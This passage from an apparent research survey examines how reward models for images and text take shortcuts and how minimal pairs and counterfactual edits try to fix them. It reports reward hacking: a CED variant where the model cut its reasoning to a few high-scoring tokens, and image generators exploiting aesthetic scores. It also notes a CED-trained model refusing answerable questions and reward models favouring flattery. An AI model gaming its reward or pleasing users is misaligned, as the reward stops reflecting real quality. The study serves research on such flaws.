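| Hardly uses any of the regions | 0.02 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The formula works as intended in the first three rows, but the last row shows a weakness. Dividing by the spread of only three numbers can turn a negligible difference into a large margin, so an answer that barely depends on the image can get full credit by luck. This should average out over many samples, but it makes the reward noisy.

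CED hides an image region by replacing its representation inside the network with the average of its neighbours. This distinguished evidence from other regions better than using zeros or random noise did. The regions are object outlines from COCO, which nobody had matched to the questions.

Before training, the researchers checked the signal and found it real but weak for any single answer. In a model's answers to 500 counting questions, hiding the evidence region lowered the answer's probability more than hiding other regions did in 63.4% of cases, against 50% by chance. With a blank image, the figure was 40.4%. For questions about whether an object is present, the figure with the real image was only 55.0%.

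### What CED added to the same training data

To isolate CED's contribution, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B twice on the same 15,314 questions for the same 2,000 steps. The model's average over nine benchmarks fell from 62.5% to 61.2% in the run that rewarded only correct answers, but reached 73.8% in the run with CED.

That 12.6-point advantage probably overstates the effect. On one benchmark, MMMU, the gap was nearly 40 points, largely because the correctness-only run had dropped from 66.2% to 36.0%. The untrained model's scores also look too low in places. It got 47.2% on HallusionBench, where the older Qwen3-VL-8B got 72.9%, so part of the gain may come from fixing some other problem, such as answers the grading software couldn't read. CED raised the average by only 1.3 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 4.6 and 5.9 points on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

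FREAK, a benchmark of images that contradict what is normally true, such as a rolling pin with a single handle, is a more relevant test. CED raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on FREAK from 12.2% to 26.4%. But SophiaVL-R1, a model trained with a reward for good reasoning and no test of image regions, scored 24.2%, so better use of evidence may not explain most of the gain.

Training with CED can also make a model decline to answer questions that don't need the image. Some items in ScienceQA come with a blank picture, such as one that asks whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose the right answer, while the model trained with CED replied that it couldn't tell from the image. Whether that reply is a mistake depends on what the developer wants, as with VitaminC's labels for sources that may be wrong.

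Another version of CED averaged the evidence margin over every token of the model's reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. The model learned to exploit this reward by cutting its reasoning to the words with the highest margins. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds" and then "2". Its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. The model earned a higher reward in training but a slightly smaller average gain on the benchmarks.

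Like blind baselines, DeFacto and CED are limited because they hide the evidence instead of changing it. A model that answers "yellow" for every banana can pass both tests, since it has to see the banana but not its colour. An edit like ChartCF's, which changes the detail the answer depends on, would expose this model.

### A judge with a consistency reward

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to improve a reward model, because it trains a judge. The judge takes a prompt and two responses, any of which may include images, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties. It was trained from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

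Before scoring, the judge has to describe the images, list the claims in each response, check the claims against its descriptions, and compare the responses on a set of criteria. It describes the images first because models attend less to images as their output gets longer.

The judge first learns from worked examples of this procedure and is then trained with GRPO. The reward is up to 0.2 points for the right format, 1 for preferring the right response, and 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, the software swaps the two responses and their labels throughout the judge's notes, deletes the final comparison and scores, and has the judge write those again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same response in its new position.

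Kumar and colleagues call this a counterfactual reward, but it concerns the order of the responses, not the content of the images. Before they added it, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second. Afterwards it chose the two nearly equally often. The reward helps correct position bias in a judge that compares two responses side by side, but it does not push a text-only scorer to use the images. If such a scorer gives one response 8 and the other 5 because of their wording, it will give the same scores in either order and earn the consistency point every time.

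Kumar and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that a judge could in principle earn the reward with consistent notes unrelated to the image, and that the reward does not encourage the judge to use images when the text alone reveals the better response. They think unrelated notes are unlikely because the judge has to commit to a description before it evaluates anything.

MJ1 got 77.0% right on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 human preferences about text and images. The model it was trained from got 58.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from 2025, got 76.3%. The source of the 18.5-point gain is unclear because Kumar and colleagues trained on 70,000 preference examples and did not report results without the consistency reward or without the structured notes.

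They tested the notes only as a prompt for the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing examples and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning examples. At that sample size, the reasoning gain could easily be chance.

They also tested the untrained model with the real images, images from other examples, or a grey square. Consistency was highest with the real images and lowest with those from other examples, and accuracy was close to chance with either replacement, so the model was evidently using the images. The trained judge could have learned text shortcuts from its 70,000 preference examples, and repeating this test on it would show whether it still uses the images.

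A consistency reward could directly test whether a judge uses the image if the swap involved the evidence. The two responses would stay in the same order, an edited image would make the other response correct, and the judge would receive the reward only if its preference reversed. This would require edited images like those in ChartCF, and the data would have to include the reversed pairs.

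## CrossPairs: one image, a true and a false description

Unlike MJ1, most reward models score one response at a time. In November 2026, Su and colleagues trained such a model on minimal pairs they call CrossPairs and compared it with the same model trained without them. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether minimal pairs make a reward model use the image.

The model scores generated images against the prompts that people typed. An ordinary preference pair for this task has one prompt and two images, so it is a same-text pair, and the text part of the score, b, cancels. The likely shortcut is therefore a, the part that depends only on the image, which in practice is mostly how attractive the image is.

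### Good looks as a shortcut

People who compare two generated images usually cast a single vote based on both how the images look and how well they match the prompt. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons and asked annotators to consider aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. If the more faithful image is often also the better-looking one, a reward model can predict many of these votes without using the prompt.

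Training an image generator on such a reward model can reveal the shortcut. Hong, Kao and colleagues did this with HPS, an earlier model in the same series as HPSv3, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The generator's aesthetic scores rose, but its images matched the objects and layout in the prompts less well, and many were over-saturated.

The evidence on HPSv3 is mixed. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator's accuracy on short prompts fell from 61.0% to 58.8% on UniGenBench++ but rose from 65.3% to 68.8% on TIIF, both tests of prompt-following. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The trained generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

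### What HPSv3 lost

Su and colleagues turned existing benchmarks into a test of visual ability, separate from taste. Each test item pairs one image with a true and a false description, and a reward model passes if it scores the true description higher, so guessing gets 50%. They compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open vision-language model they say HPSv3 was built from. Qwen has no scoring layer, so they used the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the image was a good image of the description.

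The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageRewardDB is a set of human preferences. The average covers eight visual tests, five of which are shown.

| Test | What it checks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Human preferences | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| Winoground | Same words, different arrangement | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | Objects or attributes exchanged | 95.7 | 72.1 |
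| WhatsUp | Positions | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| CV-Bench, counting | Number of objects | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| CountBench | Number of objects, up to ten | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Visual average | | 89.4 | 76.5 |

HPSv3 gained 10.2 points on preferences and lost 16.6 on Winoground (before rounding). The exact losses are uncertain because Ma and colleagues say they started from Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two Qwen models.

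Su and colleagues' own training runs don't have this problem. They started from Qwen3-2B, a smaller model, and trained it on ImageRewardDB, the dataset from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Over two months, annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Two annotators agreed on about 65% of comparisons, so a reward model with 66% accuracy predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would.

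After this training, Qwen3-2B's accuracy on ImageRewardDB rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its visual average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The drop is smaller than HPSv3's, but here the starting model is known for certain.

### Trying to preserve the starting model

Su and colleagues first tried three ways to avoid the loss without changing the data.

The first was to change the model less, either by training only its last four layers instead of the last nine or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Both methods preserved a little more visual ability but reduced preference accuracy somewhat. Checkpoints from the start of training had worse visual ability than later ones, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

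They also averaged the weights of the trained model with those of the starting model, in various proportions. No mixture beat the trained model on preferences. On the visual tests, the mixtures scored below a straight line between the two models' scores, especially when the trained model's share was small.

The third method, calibration, came closest. It drops the scoring layer and trains the probability of "Yes" directly, by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the two images' probabilities. The model kept most of its visual ability but scored about 2 points lower on preferences than a model with a scoring layer.

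Their formula may explain part of that shortfall. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the margin can't exceed 1 and the loss on a pair can't fall below 0.31. Even when the model ranks a pair correctly with complete confidence, the loss gradient with respect to the margin still has a magnitude of 0.27, so difficult pairs contribute a smaller share of the training signal. Using the log-odds of "Yes" would remove the limit, but they don't report trying it.

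### Building the pairs

For training, CrossPairs use the same format as the visual tests. Su and colleagues made them from five existing datasets.

| Source | Images | What changes in the false description | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Computer-drawn shapes | Attributes swap between objects | 8,750 |
| SpatialSense | Photos from Flickr | Left becomes right, above becomes under | 9,712 |
| VSR | Photos from COCO | The same | 6,664 |
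| TallyQA | Photos of complex scenes | The count goes up or down by one | 10,318 |
| ColorSwap | AI-generated images | Colours swap between objects | 2,000 |

They mixed these 37,444 pairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB. CrossPairs therefore make up about 24% of the 157,209 training pairs.

The new pairs needed no new images or annotation. Simple edits produced the false descriptions, except in ColorSwap, which already had them. But the method depends on annotation that others paid for. For ColorSwap, Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024) had four experts check generated images and rewrite captions to obtain 1,000 crossed sets. A developer would have to pay for new annotation to cover a skill that no existing dataset labels.

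### What the gradient argument shows

With the score split into its three parts, the margins on the two kinds of pair are

ordinary pair: a(better image) − a(worse image) + c(better image, prompt) − c(worse image, prompt)

CrossPair: b(true) − b(false) + c(image, true) − c(image, false).

On an ordinary pair, a model can lower the loss by raising a for attractive images, which leaves less training signal for c. Both descriptions in a CrossPair share the same image, so raising a doesn't lower the loss or weaken the signal for c.

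Su and colleagues split the score into only two parts, the image's average score over all prompts and a remainder. They show that the gradient on a CrossPair depends only on the remainder, and conclude that this isolates visual understanding. But the remainder contains b as well as c, so CrossPairs remove the shortcut based on the image's looks and still allow one based on wording, as in POVID.

CrossPairs also don't reduce a. Suppose a prompt asks for four stop signs. A plain image with four has an a of 0.5, a striking image with three has an a of 2, and c is 1 higher for the correct image. The correct image's margin is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so the wrong image scores higher. If CrossPairs raise the difference in c to 2, the margin becomes 0.5 and the correct image scores higher. Tests that compare two images under one prompt can show whether this difference grows enough in practice.

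### Results with and without the pairs

For the main comparison, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on the full mixture and, with the same settings, on ImageRewardDB alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Preferences only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
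| SugarCrepe, replacements | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Visual average | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

Adding the pairs left preference accuracy unchanged and raised the visual average by 6.9 points, almost back to its starting level. About two-thirds of that gain was recovery of ability that preference training had removed. Nearly all of the rest came from better counting, where the model finished well above its starting level.

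The counting gains also make the recovery look more complete than it is. Without the two counting tests, the average was 90.0% before training, 80.9% after training on preferences alone, and 86.8% with CrossPairs, so about a third of the loss remained.

Accuracy on CV-Bench's questions about spatial relations fell further with CrossPairs, although more than 16,000 of the pairs covered such relations. Those pairs probably account for much of the 19-point gain on WhatsUp, which also tests positions. Learning spatial relations from one set of descriptions evidently doesn't guarantee the same skill on another.

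Training with CrossPairs did not noticeably harm the model's ability to predict preferences. On 500 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset the model had not trained on, accuracy was 63.6% with CrossPairs and 63.2% without, a difference of two pairs.

Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with SmolVLM2-2.2B, a model with a different design. Its visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after training on preferences alone, but only to 73.6% with CrossPairs. Accuracy on ImageRewardDB was 58.4% without the pairs and 58.8% with them. This time the pairs raised accuracy on CV-Bench's relations from 55.5% to 62.9%, so the decline in Qwen3-2B may be specific to that model or that training run. Su and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across training runs with different random seeds.

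### Comparing two generated images

All eight visual tests have the same format as CrossPairs. Some also use similar material, since VSR and SugarCrepe both take their photos from COCO. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of transfer because it has one prompt and two images, as in real use. A vision-language model selected pairs in which one image followed the prompt better, and people then checked the pairs.

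| MJ-Bench category | Preferences only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| Attributes | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| Counting | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Spatial relations | 67.1 | 75.0 |
| Actions | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Overall | 62.4 | 68.0 |

This is some of the strongest evidence for CrossPairs. Both images in a pair share the prompt, so b cancels and the gain can't come from spotting false descriptions by their wording. Accuracy also rose on actions, although none of the edits changed an action.

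The gain on actions doesn't show that learning to count teaches a model to recognise actions. Qwen3-2B could probably recognise many of them before preference training, and CrossPairs may only have kept it from losing that ability. Su and colleagues don't give the untrained model's score on MJ-Bench, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

They also tested the reward models in best-of-n sampling on GenEval, a set of prompts that specify objects, colours, positions and numbers. With 50 images per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo, the model trained with CrossPairs selected a correct image for 64.5% of prompts, against 62.4% for HPSv3, the next best. With FLUX.1-Schnell, it did so for 78.1%, against 75.7% for the runner-up, CLIP, a much older model.

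Some of this lead over HPSv3 must come from differences between the models other than CrossPairs. Su and colleagues report that the version trained on preferences alone did only marginally worse, and only for some values of n and some generators.

### Reinforcement learning

The pairs made a much bigger difference when Su and colleagues used the reward models to train a generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, using prompts from Pick-a-Pic. With the CrossPairs reward model, accuracy on GenEval reached 61.5%. With the reward model trained on preferences alone, accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without them.

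One likely reason for the contrast is that reinforcement learning can keep moving the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates, while best-of-n sampling only selects from what the generator already produces. If a is large and c is weak, the generator can get more reward by making attractive images than by getting the number of stop signs right. A small difference in accuracy between two reward models can then become a large difference between the generators trained with them.

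The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Su and colleagues estimate the sampling error for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning. They also used settings that made the generator's initial images poor, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### Pairs or ordinary questions

The gains could come from the extra visual data rather than the pairing. To check, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on the same sources rewritten as ordinary questions. The model learned to answer TallyQA's questions with a number, label statements about positions true or false, choose between ColorSwap's captions, and write CLEVR's correct descriptions. They used the usual next-word loss for these tasks and trained the model's scoring layer on ImageRewardDB.

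| Training | ImageRewardDB | Visual average | Winoground | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 |
| Preferences and questions | 65.2 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 80.8 |
| Preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 |

The questions alone raised the visual average by 3.8 points and CrossPairs added another 3.1, so more than half of the gain came without pairs. In best-of-n sampling, the two methods were about equal up to 16 images per prompt, but at 50 images CrossPairs led by 1.1 points on SD-Turbo and 1.2 on FLUX.1-Schnell. Su and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning experiment with the question-trained model, so it is unclear whether ordinary questions would also have prevented the fall to 39%.

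Even the 3.1 points may not all come from pairing. Every visual test uses the scoring layer, which CrossPairs train on the visual data, while the questions train the part of the model that writes text. A fairer control would train the scoring layer on the same true and false descriptions one at a time, each with its label. If that worked as well as CrossPairs, the benefit would come from training the scoring layer on visual data rather than from pairing.

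CrossPairs use the same loss and scoring layer as the preference data, so a developer doesn't have to balance two losses. They also work for models like CLIP that can't write text.

### False descriptions that a blind model could spot

Except in ColorSwap, a CrossPair has no partner in which the false description becomes the true one, so any difference in wording between true and false descriptions can raise b.

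TallyQA's pairs are the most exposed to a scorer that reads only the text. Suppose the true count is one in 40% of them, and the false count is equally likely to be one higher or one lower. A text-only scorer could always choose the smaller positive number. It would be right whenever the true count was one and half the time otherwise, for an accuracy of 70%. Relations have a similar problem, since a lamp is more often above a table than under it. CLEVR should be safer because its scenes are random, so a description with swapped attributes is about as plausible as the original.

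Hsieh and colleagues found that training on one-sided false captions can produce gains that don't transfer well. They trained CLIP to reject captions in which a program had replaced a word. This raised accuracy on the same kind of caption to 94.5%, from 77.1% with ordinary caption training. On SugarCrepe's more natural replacements, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%.

Such training can also make a model score correct rewordings too low. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a version of CLIP trained on false captions correctly scored "brown grass" above "blue grass" for a photo, but scored "chestnut grass", which was also correct, below both. Adding correct rewordings to the training data fixed the order. This problem could matter when users describe the same scene in different words, but Su and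 colleagues did not test for it.

ColorSwap's captions form crossed sets, so they avoid the wording shortcut. But ColorSwap supplies only 1.3% of the mixture, and crossed sets can still be too narrow for the training to generalize. When Burapacheep and colleagues trained CLIP on ColorSwap alone, the share of crossed sets it got entirely right rose from 11.7% to 63.0% on ColorSwap's test but fell from 9.0% to 6.25% on Winoground.

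Su and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, which would show how well a model can pick the true description in CrossPairs from the wording alone. If the baseline did well, they could easily add mirrored pairs for the counts, since any photo with the right number of dogs would work. The results on MJ-Bench and in reinforcement learning suggest that the model learned more than text cues, but it might have learned even more from pairs without them.

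### A separate score for the prompt

Developers can also leave the preference model unchanged and add a second score for following the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes this approach. One of its preference models was trained on about 5 million votes, but the system still uses separate scores to reward what the prompt requested and penalise unwanted additions.

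Kao and colleagues replace the preference model with a list of written criteria derived from 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model, with no further training, checks each image against the list. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on UniGenBench++'s short prompts from 61.0% to 62.7%, whereas using HPSv3 as the reward lowered it.

Combining scores doesn't always solve the problem. Hong and colleagues added an object detector's score to HPS and got more balanced improvements, but the images were still over-saturated and often distorted.

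Su and colleagues don't compare CrossPairs with a score that combines two models. The simplest version would add the untrained Qwen3-2B's probability of "Yes" to the score of the model trained on preferences alone. This might give much of the same benefit with no visual training data, since CrossPairs mostly restore what Qwen3-2B could already do, but it would require running two models on each image.

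They acknowledge that they used as many pairs as the source datasets supplied without looking for the best proportion, so they don't know how the mixture should change with a larger model or more preference data. They also note that they tested only reward models with a scoring layer. They expect CrossPairs to help models that write their verdicts or compare two images at once, but have not tested this.

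## Counterfactual edits for text-only reward models

Many reward models must judge an answer using only the question and what they learned in training, without an image or document to check it against. Dataset builders can still make minimal pairs for them by editing the answer. An edit that changes quality, such as making a statement false, should change which answer scores higher, while one that changes only style, such as adding bullet points, should leave the two scores about equal.

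A simple model shows what each kind of edit does. Suppose a reward model adds up two parts:

score = w × quality + v × style.

A quality edit leaves style unchanged, so style cancels in the margin and training raises the quality weight w without affecting the style weight v. A style edit labelled as a tie pushes v towards zero. If w and v are both 1, a correct but plain answer that is one point higher on quality than a wrong answer and two points lower on style has a margin of 1 − 2 = −1, so the wrong answer scores higher. Raising w to 3 makes the margin 1, and lowering v to 0.2 makes it 0.6, so either change corrects the ranking. But if only w is raised, a wrong answer with the same quality gap still scores higher when it has more than three extra points of style.

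### How CROME makes its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine quality pairs with ties in a method called CROME. They began with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs on general questions, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. The procedure has four steps:

1. Gemini receives a question and its two answers. It names five attributes that matter for judging answers to that question, and lists what raises or lowers each one.
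2. Gemini makes five worse versions of the preferred answer and five better versions of the rejected one, changing one attribute each time. The prompt tells it to leave everything else alone.
3. A language model checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. A program puts pairs of answers, original or rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

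One question asks for a table of two causes of global warming. Gemini chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. In the less accurate version of the preferred answer, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter".

The original and quality pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. If m is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ (log σ(m) + log σ(−m)).

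This is the same as a text-only scorer's mean loss on a crossed set, so it is lowest at m = 0.

The new and original pairs together are about 21 times the size of the original dataset. To shrink the set, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on UltraFeedback and kept a new pair only if that model's predicted probability differed from the label by more than 0.2. A tie was therefore kept only if the model gave one answer more than a 70% chance of winning. The final training set had roughly 210,000 pairs, about 3.5 times as many as the original.

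Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating 600,000 rewritten answers costs $120, compared with about $300 in computing to train a reward model. The $120 estimate is based on about 500 tokens per answer, so it probably excludes the cost of the model calls that name attributes and check rewrites.

### What CROME gained

The table gives percent accuracy for reward models that score one answer at a time and were trained from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. RewardBench consists of pairs with a known better answer. Chat-Hard and Safety are two of its four categories. reWordBench rewords or reformats RewardBench's items in ways meant to preserve their meaning.

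| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| CROME | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 69.8 |

CROME lost about half a point on familiar data and gained 6 to 8 points on the two benchmarks. Its advantage over RRM on RewardBench came entirely from the safety category, and it averaged about a point less across the other three. A second version, which compares two answers side by side, did better, scoring 87.8% against RRM's 82.5% and leading in every category.

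More data doesn't explain CROME's lead, since the side-by-side RRM model scored only 82.6% with 50% more pairs. But CROME may partly be passing on Gemini's judgement. The researchers reject this because CROME's side-by-side model outscored Gemini on RewardBench, 87.9% to 85.0%. That isn't conclusive, because the model also learned from UltraFeedback and could have combined the two sources. On safety, where it gained most, it finished within a point of Gemini. The comparisons don't include a reward model trained on ordinary answers ranked by Gemini, which would show how much the edits themselves contribute.

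The side-by-side model also got 83.2% right on 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, against 63.5% for ordinary training. The global warming example suggests that the method sometimes edits style directly, although Srivastava and colleagues stress that it never does. Conciseness was one of the example's five attributes, and the less concise version is mostly padding, so some training pairs penalised length directly.

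In best-of-n sampling with 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice for 44.8% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's for 21.9%, with ties on the rest. With four answers per prompt, the figures were 28.1% and 13.9%. CROME also helped when reward models labeled pairs for DPO. The model trained on CROME's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model.

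On harmful prompts, however, giving either reward model more answers to choose from made the selected answers less safe, though the increase in successful attacks was smaller with CROME. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 32, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

### What the mismatched questions teach

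The three-part split of the score also works here if the question replaces the evidence. When neither answer fits the question, c should be about the same for both, so a tie label pushes their text parts, b, towards equality. This targets the shortcut Mao and colleagues found, where the reward model scores answers without using the prompt.

However, these ties constrain the model only when both answers are irrelevant. A reward model could still add a point for bullet points only when an answer fits its question. This bonus, which belongs to c, satisfies every mismatched tie and still lowers the loss on the original pairs if people tended to prefer bullet points. The researchers similarly write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers.

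Their own comparison of different kinds of ties fits this explanation. The table shows the side-by-side model's gains over RRM in percentage points. For "content-matched" ties, the question stays the same, and a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

| Ties added to the quality pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
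|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Mismatched question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Content-matched | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Mismatched and content-matched | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Ties with mismatched questions helped most on RewardBench, and almost all of that benefit came from Chat-Hard, where some wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction. Learning to check relevance should help with those answers. On reWordBench, which tests sensitivity to surface changes, mismatched ties did slightly worse than no ties, and content-matched ties did best. Srivastava and colleagues chose mismatched questions for the final method, partly because the content-matched rewrites were imperfect. A developer who worries mainly about style might prefer content-matched ties.

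### Five exaggerated styles

Whether a style edit should leave the preference unchanged depends on what people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five habits of language models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each habit, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with the habit exaggerated. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

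The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, also well above the human rate. They chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. Three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

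The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the cases where only one answer had it. A reward model can lower its training loss by learning even this slight preference.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given habit and used GPT-4o to add that habit to the rejected answer. They then paired the edited answer with the original preferred answer, which remained the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per habit and fine-tuned the reward models on them. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

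| Habit | Choosing the exaggerated version | Disagreeing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. But with only 100 pairs per habit, jargon and vagueness are the only habits for which the fall in disagreement is clearly larger than sampling error. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2% and the preference for jargon to just over 23%.

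The increases for lists and flattery show the risk of deciding in advance that a style is bad. The reward models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's, so training against lists could only move the models away from human preferences.

These are also not minimal pairs, because the preferred answer was already better than the rejected one before GPT-4o added jargon. A reward model can therefore rank many of the new pairs correctly without changing how it treats jargon. Comparing the same answer with and without jargon would isolate the effect of jargon on the model's score.

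### Changing the length or the content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, focused on length and edited it separately from content. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs from a collection of 699,000, choosing pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then made about 474,000 edits that changed an answer's length but kept its content, and about 471,000 that changed the content but kept the length.

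The researchers used the first kind to find pairs that a reward model had judged by length. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about B's length without changing its content, giving A′. If the model prefers B to A′, its original preference probably depended on length. The researchers counted a pair as biased when more than half of the edited versions reversed the preference, which happened for 47.4% of pairs.

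For training, they kept the reversed comparisons, in which B was labelled better than A′, and added pairs in which the original A was labelled better than A″, a version of the same length with different and supposedly worse content. The final set had about 412,000 pairs.

The first label is doubtful because it comes from the same reward model whose bias the researchers wanted to remove, and in the case above it reverses the dataset's original preference for A. If shortening A removed something useful, B may win only because the edit was bad.

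Kim and colleagues tested the result on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers. They chose pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, so a scorer that always prefers the longer answer would get 0%. Fine-tuning an existing reward model on all the new pairs raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. The model had therefore stopped favouring length, but it did no better than chance on these pairs.

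Its RewardBench results have the same problem. Average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Before the training, accuracy was 71.8% on ordinary chat and 33.4% on safety; afterward, every category was between 49% and 53%. Training on the edits appears to have removed a preference that helped on chat and hurt on safety, without adding much to replace it. However, on RewardBench-2, a harder benchmark, accuracy on factual questions rose from 36.4% to 46.1%.

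The results were more encouraging when Kim and colleagues used each reward model to train a generator, OpenLLaMA-3B, and compared its answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. With the new reward model, OpenLLaMA won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.5% with the old one, and its answers were 45% shorter on average. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. The new reward model must therefore have retained some useful signal that RewardBench didn't detect.

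### Edits that only set the weights

Edits can also be used to find suspect training pairs, without labelling the edited answers. *DynaCF* does this, making its edits with simple rules instead of a language model. The rules remove headings and bullet points from the preferred answer, cut repetition, tone down confident phrases or shorten the text. For maths and code, *DynaCF* discards any edit that loses a number from the original.

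During training, the current reward model scores both the original and the edited versions. Let s be the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected answer win. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the formatting lowers a margin from 1.2 to 0.9, the weight is 0.7. If it lowers the margin to −0.2, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. But the formula depends on the absolute size of the scores. A fall from 8 to 7 is a small relative change, but it also gives a weight of 0.1, so the formula could give many good pairs very little weight when a model's scores are widely spread.

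With the reward model Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, with about 12% more compute. On the benchmark's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. As in the length study, the bias towards the wrong answer disappeared, but accuracy only reached chance. The larger Qwen3-8B rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were meant to reveal.

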